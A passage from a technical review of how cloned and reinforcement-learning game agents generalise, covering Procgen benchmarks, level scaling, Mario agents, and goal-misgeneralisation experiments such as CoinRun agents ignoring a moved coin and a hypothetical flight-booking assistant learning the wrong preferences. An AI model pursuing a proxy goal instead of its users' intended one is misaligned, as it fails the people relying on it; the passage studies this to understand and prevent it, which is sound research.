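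| BCQ | 0.28 | 0.05 | 8.28 | 7.02 |
| CQL | 0.29 | 0.09 | 8.58 | 7.22 |
| IQL | 0.37 | 0.11 | 8.52 | 7.74 |

Plain cloning had the best average on new levels and the best score in 12 of the 16 games. At least one of the three offline reinforcement learning methods beat it in BossFight, StarPilot, BigFish and FruitBot. But cloning had a larger average gap than all three, so a ranking by gap alone would have put it behind them.

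In CoinRun, the demonstrator's average score in the recordings was 9.64. The clone nearly matched the demonstrator on the training levels, where it got the coin 95% of the time, but it got the coin in 83% of new levels.

Clones did much worse on new levels in games where the route differs from level to level. In Heist they scored 7.78 on training levels and 2.42 on new ones, below the 3.15 Keshari measured for random play. In Maze they fell from 9.00 to 4.46, below the 5 points that a policy that can't see the game earns on the easy setting. These clones had learned to play the recorded levels well but had learned almost nothing that helped on new ones.

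All six methods did worse on average than PPO on new levels. Mediratta and colleagues suggest that PPO learns better because it collects its own data and so meets a wider range of situations. PPO also trained on more data, with 25 million steps of experience compared with 1 million recorded transitions for the other methods.

When the researchers trained and tested agents on a single level, most of the methods did about as well as PPO in most games, and many reached the maximum score in CoinRun. The methods therefore start to have difficulty when the data span many levels.

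The other experiment trained agents on an equal mix of play from the expert and from a half-trained agent. Cloning still had the best average score on new levels. In CoinRun, the clone scored 7.90 on training levels and 7.77 on new ones, so the gap almost disappeared. But the clone trained only on expert play scored higher on new levels, at 8.26.

### More levels or more recordings

Mediratta and colleagues then asked what kind of additional data helps. In one comparison, they kept the data at 1 million transitions and drew them from 200, 400, 800, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 levels. With more levels, scores on new levels rose for all six methods while scores on the training levels hardly changed, so the gap between the two narrowed.

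In a second comparison, they kept the 200 levels and increased the data from 1 million to 5 million and then 10 million transitions. Scores rose slightly on both training and new levels, and the gap between them stayed about the same. They also recorded ten episodes per level on sets of 200 to 1,000 levels, so that the data grew along with the number of levels. The gap again narrowed slightly for most methods.

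The largest level counts may overstate how many levels the recordings contain. If an episode lasts about 100 steps, 1 million transitions contain about 10,000 episodes. With random sampling, those episodes would cover about 6,300 of 10,000 levels or about 9,500 of 100,000. The last step of the comparison therefore makes ten times as many levels available, but would increase the number in the recordings by only about half.

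The second comparison also has a weakness. The researchers trained on 1 million transitions until the validation score stopped improving, but they always made three passes through the sets of 5 million and 10 million, which may have been too few or too many. Still, it is plausible that the extra recordings added little. At 100 steps per episode, 1 million transitions already include about 50 episodes of each of the 200 levels, and the 450 more per level in the largest set show the same platforms and saws.

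More varied behaviour in the training data did not make up for a lack of varied levels. The researchers also sampled up to 10 million transitions from the demonstrator's entire training history, including its early, clumsy play. Agents cloned from this data scored below zero on the normalised scale, even on the training levels.

They also tested agents on WebShop, a simulated shopping site where an agent has to find and buy a product that matches a written description. Agents cloned from human demonstrations of 398 instructions scored only somewhat lower on new instructions than on the ones used in training. With longer training, scores rose on the training instructions and started to fall on the new ones. In a separate test with recordings from a trained agent, scores improved up to about 500 episodes and then levelled off. Adding episodes in that test also added instructions, so it doesn't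 show whether the improvement came from more data or more varied data.

### Why variety might help

These results fit the idea that more varied levels make spurious cues less reliable. Suppose a particular background occurs in 5 of 200 training levels, and the first obstacle in each level is equally likely to be a saw or an enemy. The chance that all five levels have the same first obstacle is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16. With many backgrounds and many other details, some such coincidences are almost certain, and a clone can use them to predict the demonstrator's jumps. With 10,000 levels, the same background occurs in about 250, and the chance that they all have the same first obstacle is practically zero. Recording ten times as many demonstrations on the original five levels would not remove the coincidence. Xing and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about overlap between data sets in their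 analysis of robot data.

There is similar evidence from reinforcement learning. *DRED* (2024) estimates how much information an agent's policy carries about which training level the agent is in. Across different ways of choosing Procgen levels for training, agents with higher estimates tended to have larger generalisation gaps. An agent needs to identify the level to use a cue that holds only in that level.

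The comparison by Mediratta and colleagues does not prove this account, because the demonstrator changed along with the levels. For each number of levels, they trained a new PPO agent on those levels and recorded it. An agent trained on only 200 levels may have memorised when to jump in each one, and its clone would then copy decisions that depend on details of the level. An agent trained on 10,000 levels probably plays more consistently across levels, so some of the benefit could come from a better demonstrator. Recording the same demonstrator on 200 levels and on 10,000 would separate the two effects.

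More levels also show the clone more situations. A clone that attends to all the right features can still misjudge a combination of chasm and enemy that it has never seen, and additional levels would correct this without making any spurious cue less reliable. A higher score on new levels therefore doesn't show whether the clone relies less on spurious cues or has just seen more situations. More levels also can't make a cue less reliable if the generator builds it into all of them, such as the position of CoinRun's coin.

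### Transformers that see the history

Mediratta and colleagues observe that the transformers came close to plain cloning on training levels but fell well behind on new ones. The contrast looks smaller in the table's averages because they include four games (BossFight, StarPilot, Chaser and FruitBot) where the transformers were already clearly worse in training. In the other 12 games, the Decision Transformer averaged 0.49 on training levels, compared with 0.50 for plain cloning. On new levels it averaged 0.08, compared with 0.18.

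Miner accounts for more than 40% of that last difference. In Miner, the Decision Transformer scored 11.42 on training levels and 1.47 on new ones, while plain cloning scored 12.36 and 7.85. In CoinRun, the two methods differed by only 0.18 on new levels, which could be chance.

No experiment has established the reason, so the following explanations are conjectures. One is the copycat problem. The transformers receive the agent's previous actions as input, so they can lower their loss by repeating them. But repeating actions should also hurt performance on training levels. The copycat problem might therefore help explain BossFight, where the Decision Transformer scored 1.01 on training levels and plain cloning scored 7.16. It does not by itself explain Miner, where the transformers played the training levels well.

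The Miner result fits memorisation better. A single frame may look much the same in several levels, but a sequence of ten or thirty frames and actions can identify the level and the agent's progress through it. The network can then reproduce the demonstrator's next action, which it cannot do in a new level because it has no demonstration of that level to draw on.

Mediratta and colleagues note that Miner is one of the most random games in Procgen. Randomness could make histories less useful, but the training levels are just as random, so it could not be the whole explanation. The transformer itself may also need more varied data than a simpler network. The shortest history the researchers tried was five steps, so their results cannot separate the effect of the history from that of the architecture. Testing a transformer that sees only the current frame would separate them.

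### Clones of mixed and random play

*Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower cloning scores. Its dataset also had 1 million transitions from 200 levels per game, but combined recordings of expert, half-trained and random play. The clones scored 5.31 on new CoinRun levels. The table compares scores on new levels for these clones, the two kinds of clone that Mediratta and colleagues trained, and an agent that Güzel and colleagues trained by their own method.

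| Game | Clone of expert play | Clone of expert and half-trained play | Clone of expert, half-trained and random play | Güzel and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 8.26 | 7.77 | 5.31 | 6.20 |
| Ninja | 5.88 | 5.23 | 4.22 | 5.15 |
| Jumper | 5.68 | 4.63 | 3.92 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.46 | 4.77 | 4.03 | 5.41 |
| CaveFlyer | 4.92 | 4.05 | 3.12 | 3.87 |
| Heist | 2.42 | 2.37 | 2.10 | 2.91 |
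| Miner | 7.85 | 6.56 | 4.68 | 5.61 |

The CoinRun score of 5.31 is barely above the 5 points of a policy that cannot see the game, most likely because the demonstrations were poor. Cloning copies good and bad actions in the proportions found in the data. If a third of the data were random and the clone could not tell from a frame who was playing, about a third of the actions it sampled would be random too. We can therefore learn very little about shortcuts from a score this low.

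Güzel and colleagues also tested both kinds of transformer. In Miner, both again scored far below plain cloning, at about 1.1 against 4.68. In the other six games, their scores were mostly close to those of plain cloning, and the Decision Transformer did slightly better in Maze. The transformers' weakness on new levels may therefore be limited to a few games.

The researchers' own method first trains a world model, a network that predicts the next frame and reward from earlier frames and actions. An agent is then trained by reinforcement learning on the model's predictions. Unlike a clone, it can use the rewards to tell good actions from bad ones. The method also selects the starting frames from which the agent still has the most to learn. Without this selection, the agent scored 5.36 in CoinRun, about the same as the clone, so most of the improvement there depended on how the starting frames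 were chosen.

The method beat cloning from the same data in all seven games. In Jumper, Maze and Heist it also scored higher than the clone of expert play, though the two sets of scores come from separate studies. Every imagined episode starts from a frame of the original 200 levels, and the model was trained only on levels with the coin on the right, so this kind of variety is unlikely to break the link between the coin and its position.

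### Uneven data in offline reinforcement learning

Mediratta and colleagues suspect that offline reinforcement learning gives weak results because it is too cautious. An agent that avoids actions missing from its training data may fall back on poor ones in an unfamiliar level. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that the amount of caution matters less than whether it is consistent across equivalent situations.

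Their test case is a simulated arm that has to bring its hand to the centre of a circle. The arm's shoulder is fixed somewhere on the circle, and rotating the whole scene does not change which joint movements are right. The researchers trained a network on action values from four shoulder positions, 90 degrees apart, and tested it at other positions. They deliberately set the training values too low, either in the same way at all four positions or in a way that broke the symmetry between them.

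Both networks performed perfectly at the training positions when values were up to 1 point too low, an error roughly equal to the highest total reward available. At new positions, the network with consistent errors scored 0.99 and the other scored 0.68. When the researchers increased the largest error to 10, the consistent network still scored 0.99, while the other fell to 0.23 and also failed in training. They proved that, for very wide networks and under fairly strict assumptions, consistent pessimism can be arbitrarily large without harming generalisation, while milder pessimism that breaks the symmetry can ruin it.

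A fixed set of recordings can easily produce such inconsistencies. A demonstrator may have tried an action in one level but never in a nearly identical situation in another. A cautious method will then value the same action differently in the two levels, for a reason unrelated to the task. Plain cloning does not estimate values, so it avoids this problem, which may partly explain why it did better in Procgen. That link is speculative, since Weltevrede and colleagues tested neither cloning nor Procgen.

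### Copying a trained agent into new networks

Distillation trains a new network to reproduce the outputs of a trained one, and is closely related to behavioural cloning. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, proposes it as a remedy for memorisation in reinforcement learning and studies its effect on generalisation in Procgen games. Early in training, an agent's targets have little structure because they depend on its own predictions, which are still poor. Lyle argues that fitting these targets makes the network prone to memorising. A new network that learns only from the finished agent skips this stage.

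This seems to conflict with the results of Mediratta and colleagues, whose clones were also copies of trained agents but did worse on new levels than the originals. The reason may be that distillation provides more information per frame. In distillation, the new network is usually trained on the old one's probabilities for all actions, whereas a clone is trained only on the action the demonstrator took. If the demonstrator is about equally likely to jump or wait, the probabilities show this in a single frame, but a clone needs many similar frames to learn it. Nobody has compared the two methods directly on the Mediratta recordings, so this too is a conjecture.

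Researchers can also distil one agent into several networks and average their outputs. In earlier work on such ensembles, Weltevrede and colleagues proved limits on how far performance can fall in new contexts, again under symmetry assumptions. A simple calculation shows what averaging can do. Suppose that, on a frame from a new level, each network's output has an error b that all of them share, plus an independent error with variance σ². The expected squared error of the average of K networks is

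b² + σ²/K

Adding networks reduces the second term, which includes chance effects of each network's training. It doesn't change the first term, which includes the effect of any shortcut that all the networks share.

### Scaling to 50,000 Mario levels

The clearest recent measurements of the effect of more training levels come from agents that learned from reward. In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) trained PPO agents on 100 to 50,000 generated levels of Super Mario Bros. and tested them on 1,000 held-out levels. All the agents earned reward for finishing a level and for each new stretch of 16 tiles. The "runner" earned no other reward, the "killer" also earned reward for defeating enemies, and the "collector" also earned it for picking up coins and power-ups. The table shows the share of held-out levels that each agent won.

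| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1% | 22.2% | 20.2% |
| 1,000 | 46.2% | 54.0% | 53.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.0% | 82.3% | 75.1% |
| 50,000 | 64.8% | 68.0% | 85.5% |

A level counted as won if the agent reached the goal in any of ten attempts. The runner won 64.8% of levels, so its success rate per attempt could be anywhere from about 6%, if it succeeded once on each level it won, to 65%, if it succeeded every time on those levels.

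Beyond 10,000 levels, the runner hardly improved and the killer got worse. Arimura and colleagues suggest that training time was the limit. Every agent practised for the same number of steps, so an agent trained on 50,000 levels saw each one less often, and fighting enemies may take more practice than running past them. They also note that they varied the number of levels but did not measure how much the levels differed.

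The Mario study also tested imitation of human players, using 50 recordings for each playing style and an adversarial method related to GAIL instead of behavioural cloning. Agents trained only by imitation chose the same action as the human in 39.7% of held-out human situations, compared with 1.5% for agents trained on reward, but they did not learn to win levels. Adding the imitation signal to a competent reward-trained agent worked better. These agents agreed with the human players 32.4% of the time and kept much of their original playing style.

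## Altered levels that separate the cue from the goal

The clones that Mediratta and colleagues trained reached the coin in 83% of new CoinRun levels. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the score does not show whether the clones were heading for the coin or just moving right. Testing this requires moving the coin. Researchers have run this kind of test many times on agents trained by reinforcement learning, but applying those results to cloned agents requires further argument.

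### Building the test

In an altered-level test, the experimenter guesses which cue the agent may be using and generates levels in which that cue and the goal call for different actions. The trained agent plays these levels without further training, and the experimenter records whether it follows the cue or the goal. The experimenter also has to check that the agent still plays competently, because an early failure, such as falling into the first chasm, does not show which one it follows.

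Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give an exact condition for a level that separates the two. Let R be the true goal and P the proxy goal that the cue suggests, and let V_R(π; θ) be the expected score of policy π in level θ when R does the scoring. A level cannot separate the goals if every policy that is best for P is also best for R. It separates them by a margin C if some policy π that is best for P satisfies

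max V_R(·; θ) − V_R(π; θ) > C

The condition requires only one such policy, so other policies that pursue the proxy may still collect the true reward by accident. For example, a player heading for the end of a CoinRun level may run into a coin in the middle. A score on altered levels therefore means little unless the experimenter knows how often this happens.

### The coin in a new place

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known test in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels, then placed the coin at random, reachable positions in new levels. The agents avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. An expanded 2022 version of the paper, with Langosco as first author, called this goal misgeneralisation, the name now in general use.

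Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how often such an agent still gets the coin in *CoinRun*. Their agent, trained on the same number of levels for the same number of steps, collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 altered levels. A policy that ignored the screen and chose at random among moving right, up-right and down-right collected it in 55.50%. The difference is too large to be chance in so many levels, but it doesn't show that the trained agent sought the coin, since that agent also avoids hazards that kill the random policy. The agent's behaviour is better evidence of what it sought. In one level, it had passed the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin in view behind it. Someone who saw only the 59% figure might conclude that the agent had partly learned to look for coins.

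A cleaner control keeps the same agent but hides the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with this control and found that the average reward hardly changed, so the agent had been hitting the coin by accident. Koch and colleagues had used PPO to train agents with no memory of earlier frames. The agents in *Goal Misgeneralization* had this memory and learned by a different algorithm, on about 100 million levels, so neither PPO nor the missing memory can explain the failure. Videos on the paper's project page show an agent dodging monsters until it reaches the end of the level, where it stays until time runs out.

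Analysing a network on ordinary levels would not have predicted this. Hilton and colleagues had earlier studied a CoinRun agent whose value estimate, its prediction of future reward, appeared to respond to the coin. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) applied the same tools to levels with a moved coin, and the positive response to the coin mostly disappeared. In one episode they followed throughout, the estimate rose far more when the right-hand wall came into view. Hilton commented that the agent had trained on the original CoinRun, while the altered levels came from the Procgen version, so the coin's position was not the only change. The wall seems to matter more than the coin, but the images of the network's responses don't show how much more.

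### Lost ability and wrong goals

When the coin is moved, Koch and colleagues count a capability failure if the agent dies or gets stuck, and a goal failure if it reaches the end of the level without the coin. An agent with the first problem needs to play better, but better play would only make an agent with the second problem reach the end without the coin more reliably.

Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it often had a partner that already knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers turned its visual input upside down, it got stuck in one place. When they instead replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and was penalised repeatedly. It scored far below an agent acting at random,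 even though it could observe the penalties.

Under their definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system in a new setting is able to achieve the intended goal but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. They provisionally count a system as able to do a task if a little extra training would make it do the task well. Running past the coin therefore counts as goal misgeneralisation only if a little extra training would teach the agent to collect coins in unusual places, which is plausible for an agent that already jumps between platforms.

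Koch and colleagues also worked on a measure of whether behaviour is directed at a goal. It computes the probability of an agent's path through a 20×20 grid in two ways. The first averages over policies that each head for some square, with occasional random moves. The second averages over "devices", which react to the cell in front of them according to a fixed table. A path that is much more probable under the first calculation looks like the pursuit of a goal. In CoinRun, a policy that only presses "right" resembles a device, while one that heads for the right-hand wall is pursuing a goal. Both miss the coin, but they would behave differently in a level where the wall was somewhere else.

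### Mazes, keys and chests

Koch and colleagues ran three more experiments of the same design, all in games adapted from Procgen.

| Game | Training levels | Altered levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the far right | Coin at a random place | Ran past it to the end |
| Maze, first version | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese at a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
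| Maze, second version | Yellow gem at a random place | A yellow star and a red gem | Went to the star, apart from occasionally getting stuck |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chest |

In CoinRun and the first maze, the cue is a position. Koch and colleagues suggest that agents learned it because it gives a simple rule for acting, such as moving as far right as possible. That explanation fits CoinRun better than the maze. As a reader called adamShimi objected under the post by jbkjr and Langosco, reaching the corner of the maze requires finding a way around the walls. In the second maze, position doesn't help, and the agent has to choose between two properties of the object it trained on.

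In the keys and chests environment, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Keys are scarce in the training levels, so an agent that picks up every key it can find does well. In the altered levels, keys are plentiful and half of them are useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. A person recording demonstrations in levels with scarce keys would also pick up nearly all of them, so a policy cloned from those demonstrations could form the same habit.

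An agent may follow the cue in some levels and the goal in others. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of Langosco's maze agents, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in the 5×5 squares at the upper right. In some new mazes it ignored the cheese and went to the corner, but in others it did not. They concluded that it pursues several goals depending on the context. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested an agent in 122 mazes that differed only in the position of the cheese, and mapped the positions where the agent found it. Such a map can show whether the agent fails occasionally wherever the cheese is or always fails beyond a certain distance from the corner, which an average over random mazes would hide.

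### How many altered levels training needs

Koch and colleagues also trained a series of CoinRun agents with the coin placed at random in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of levels, and tested all of them with the coin always placed at random. As the share rose, the agents ran past the coin to the end of the level less often. The researchers show the rates in a chart, which others have read differently. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe 2% as enough to prevent goal misgeneralisation, whereas adamShimi reads the chart as showing that 2% only cut goal failures to about a third. adamShimi also noticed that capability failures became more frequent, and suggested that agents trained with a few altered levels learn that they should do something more complicated than going right before they are able to do it.

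Even a third would be a large effect for so few levels, because most altered levels hardly penalise the wrong rule. Going right failed in about 41% of altered levels for Armstrong and colleagues' agent. At that rate, if 2% of levels are altered, the alterations cause the rule to fail in at most 0.8% of episodes, since some of the failures are deaths that would have happened anyway.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that training may leave a penalty of this size uncorrected. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels separate the proxy from the goal. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average score is at most α below the best. If training can stop anywhere within ε of the best score, it can end with this policy when α ≤ ε. In the original CoinRun experiments, the better network still failed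 in 1.7% of levels after training on unlimited levels, more than 0.8%. Under the theorem, the agent trained with 2% random coins could therefore have ignored the coin, but in most cases it apparently did not. Whether training leaves the proxy policy in place also depends on how the network learns.

In their own experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found agents that kept following the proxy when a higher share of training levels separated it from the intended goal. They built three maze games and trained agents on fresh levels throughout. They tested shares from 0.001% to 10%, as well as 0% and 100%.

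| Game | Proxy goal | Share of separating levels at which ordinary training worked |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the upper left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents scored well on ordinary levels and, by the proxy's standard, on altered levels, so they had not lost their ability to play. Much longer training helped only slightly in the dish game. Some altered levels had no solution, which would lower any agent's score, so the researchers used agents trained entirely on altered levels to show how high a score was possible.

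Experimenters can also vary the coin's position a little in many levels instead of a lot in a few. Shah and colleagues trained agents with the coin at 80, 90 or 100% of the level's length, each equally often, so it was short of the end in two thirds of the levels. These agents collected coins anywhere in the level. The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied had trained with the goal at varying positions within a 5×5 corner, but it still went to the corner in some mazes. The two games and training procedures differ in many ways, so it is unclear why a small range sufficed in one and not in the other. Experimenters who vary a cue in training still have to test the agent well outside the training range.

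### Colour, shape and the random seed

The agent that preferred a yellow star to a red gem seems to have chosen by colour rather than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to find out why. They started from the 2022 version of the experiment, in which the agent trains on a yellow line and then chooses between a yellow gem and a red line. The game shrinks its picture from 512×512 to 64×64 pixels before the agent receives it, and in 100 sampled levels the line vanished completely in about half, while the gem vanished in only about 20%. Agents that went to the gem therefore often had no line to choose, which makes the test weaker evidence that they preferred colour.

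Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler game with 5×5 mazes, no dead ends and objects in pure colours. Training an agent took 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the levels it trains on. Each agent then played 1,000 new mazes with two objects in each.

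They measured competence and preference separately. A trained agent needed 4 steps on average to reach an object, and a random agent needed 96. To measure how often the agent reached an object by accident, they paired the yellow line with an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object in 80% of mazes as a full preference for it.

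Most agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. When the line was green, many agents preferred it, while others still preferred the gem. When the line was blue, some agents lost much of their ability to reach anything.

The likely explanation is how computers store colour. An image consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in the red and green channels and dark in the blue one, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either of the first two. In the green channel, a green line looks just like the line from training, so an agent that relies on that channel goes to it. An agent that relies on the red channel may see only the gem. On this account, the colour preference is partly a side effect of which channel the agent happened to use. An agent that picks the green line over the yellow gem is choosing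 by shape, because both objects are bright in the green channel.

Patterned backgrounds complicated the comparison because they were not equally strong in all channels. On a black background, the agents divided about evenly between a red line and a green one, though many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between those two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how it chose between a yellow gem and a red line, which supports the explanation but leaves much of the variation unexplained. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on a red line against black, where only one channel showed the line. They expected these agents to agree with one another, but the agents again divided about evenly when offered a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

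Chance alone produced very unusual agents. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, and it was highly competent. An altered-level test on one trained agent shows only how that agent behaves, so an experimenter has to repeat the training with different seeds to learn what the training method tends to produce.

### Preferences across many objects

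Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, varied the training task instead of the seed. Each object had one of three colours (red, blue or black) and one of four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring). They trained one agent for each of the 12 possible objects to reach it in 8×8 mazes. They then trained eight copies of each agent, each on a different second object, which added 96 agents for a total of 108. For the test, they added green and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 mazes with each pair.

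The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score v for each agent and assumed that the agent chooses A over B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(v_A − v_B))

The scores were fitted to three quarters of the pairs. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, they correctly predicted which object the agent more often reached first, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The agents in this analysis had trained only with one object in the maze, so they had never been rewarded for choosing one object over another.

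Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour did. The cross had the strongest influence. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the walls were also black. Goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second stage, even for features that the second object lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and it valued the second object's new feature less than it otherwise would have.

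Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the current goal's features until the sum reaches a fixed level. In a simplified version with a level of 1 and equally noticeable features, training on a blue cross gives 0.5 to blue and 0.5 to the cross. If the next goal is a red cross, it starts at 0.5 because of its shape, so training adds only another 0.5, split equally between red and the cross. The cross ends at 0.75, blue at 0.5 and red at 0.25. Such an agent would prefer a blue ring to a red ring, although its most recent reward came from a red object. Brown and Young fitted the full model only to agents trained in one stage, and it also predicted the choices of agents trained in two. A variant that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order accounts for only a small part of the differences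 between agents.

The two studies seem to disagree about colour and shape, but they tested different things.

| | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per training task | 100 or 512, with different seeds | 1 |
| Colours of training objects | Mostly yellow or white, bright in two or three channels | Red or blue, bright in one channel, and black |
| Shapes of training objects | Line | Cross, plus, diamond, ring |
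| Network | IMPALA | Shallower network with three convolutional layers |

Choices in the 2023 study depended on the channel because yellow shares one channel with red and another with green. Brown and Young's colours do not overlap in this way. Agents in their mazes might therefore follow colour, since an agent that looked for brightness in a single channel would miss objects of another colour altogether. This also depends on the floor, which could not have been black because the walls were. On a white floor, for example, a red cross and a blue cross would both appear dark in the green channel, and a network that used that channel would treat them alike.

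Brown and Young used one seed per task, so their results show tendencies across many agents but not how much chance determined any one agent's choices. The 2023 study shows the effect of chance, but for only a few objects. Neither study supports a general rule that agents prefer colour or that they prefer shape.

### From rewards to recordings

All of these agents learned from reward, while a clone learns from recordings, but the data is ambiguous in both cases. Recordings from ordinary levels fit "go to the coin" and "go to the wall" equally well, as the example with the moved coin showed. In the reward experiments, two rules also fit equally well, and training settled on the unintended one. This does not prove that cloning would settle on the same rule, since that depends on the network and the training procedure.

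Recordings may contain slightly more or slightly less information than rewards do. A reinforcement learning agent gets no reward if it reaches the wall but misses the coin, and a skilled demonstrator's recordings contain no such episode. But a person who overshoots the coin and turns back leaves a few frames in which the two rules disagree. Such frames would be rare in good play, and a clone could fit them in other ways.

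Shah and colleagues describe two cases of this failure in systems that learned from examples instead of rewards. In one, they showed the language model Gopher ten worked problems, such as evaluating j + o − 6, in which the solver first asks for the values of two unknowns and then answers. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher generated a question about the value of 6. All ten worked problems had included questions, so they were consistent with both "ask something, then answer" and "ask for what you don't know".

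The other example is an imaginary assistant that learns to book flights from a customer's past choices. The customer chooses a direct night flight that costs 7 units over a night flight with a stop for 4 and a daytime flight with a stop for 8. She dislikes cost, stops and night flights, and her true weights for them are −1, −5 and −3. These weights give the three flights scores of −10, −12 and −13, so the direct flight scores highest. It also scores highest with weights of 1, −5 and 2, which favour expensive night flights and give scores of 9, 1 and 3. Her other recorded choice fits both sets of weights too. When two direct flights are available, an assistant that has learned the second set books the more expensive one at night.

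No published experiment seems to have cloned a CoinRun player and then moved the coin. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) came closest, but it cloned a CoinRun agent to study generalisation to new combinations of graphics and layout, not new coin positions. The closest evidence about imitators comes from Labyrinth, where clones solved hardly any mazes after the start and the goal moved, and from MAGICAL, where an agent with a fixed camera failed once its goal region had moved.

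Before testing a CoinRun clone on levels with moved coins, the experimenter should let the demonstrator play those levels, a control that the reward experiments did not need. The demonstrator in that 2020 study was a PPO agent trained on ordinary levels, and so were those of Mediratta and colleagues. Such an agent may itself run past a moved coin, and a clone that did the same would be imitating it accurately. Adding levels with moved coins to the training set would not help with such a demonstrator, because the recordings would show it running past the coins. If the demonstrator collects the moved coins and its clone, trained only on ordinary levels, does not, the fault arose in the cloning. A person would be a suitable demonstrator, and so would an agent trained with the coin in many places. Hiding the coin from the clone, as Shah and colleagues did with their agent, would show how many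 of its successes were accidental.

### Whether "move right" is a mistake

One can object that these agents made no error. Going right was correct in every level they trained on, and their training did not specify that the coin was the goal. A person would guess it, but only because people know that coins in video games are for collecting. The objection is stronger for the second maze, since nothing about a yellow gem determines whether a yellow star or a red gem is the proper substitute.

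Koch and colleagues accept that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to pick out the coin, but reply that this is the problem. The designer wants the agent to reach the coin, the data are equally consistent with reaching the wall, and the agent will pursue one of them when a level separates the two. Shah and colleagues describe the feedback in such cases as correct but underspecified. As the objection implies, the learning algorithm made no error in fitting its data. But that doesn't help someone who needs the coin, because the data never included the intention that makes "move right" wrong.

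The objection also applies only when the training data do not distinguish the cue from the goal. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, agents could still head for the corner when several levels in a hundred had rewarded them for going elsewhere. Shah and colleagues describe a similar result in a game where apples earn points, monsters cost points and shields only protect against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them. In 200-step episodes, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes experienced periods without monsters and did not do this. The 25-step episodes contained enough information to tell shields from apples, because only apples earned points, but the agents still learned a rule that valued both.

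## Training methods meant to remove shortcuts

Levels that break a spurious cue are hard to obtain, so many researchers have changed the training instead of the levels. Some constrain the network so that the cue is harder to use. Others add information that recorded actions lack, such as where the demonstrator was looking. Researchers have tested several of these methods only on new levels similar to the training levels, and a higher score there does not show that the agent has stopped using a shortcut that works in both.

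### Removing positions from the features

Yin, Gao and Chen (2022) observe in *Spatial Generalization of Visual Imitation Learning with Position-Invariant Regularization* that clones memorise where objects appear in the image, although the useful information is usually their positions relative to one another. Their method, POINT, penalises a clone when the absolute position of whatever it relies on can be inferred from its internal features.

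The clone has two parts: an encoder f, which turns an image s into features, and a policy head π, which chooses an action from those features. During training, a technique called GradCAM++ produces a heatmap of the parts of the image that most influenced the clone's choice. The algorithm draws a point p from the hot areas, which usually lie on objects. A second network, the discriminator D, receives a point and a set of features and estimates the probability that both came from the same image. It can do this well only if the features contain information about the point's position, so the encoder learns to make it fail. The loss for the encoder and policy head is

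L = E[ −log π(aᵢ | f(sᵢ)) + λ log D(pᵢ, f(sᵢ)) ]

The first term is the ordinary cloning loss. The second, weighted by λ (1 in MAGICAL and 0.1 in Procgen), falls when the discriminator gives a true pair a lower probability. At the optimum of the underlying game between the two networks, the features carry no information about p. Yin and colleagues found training on the exact game unstable and used the loss above instead, so this guarantee does not strictly apply to the clones they tested.

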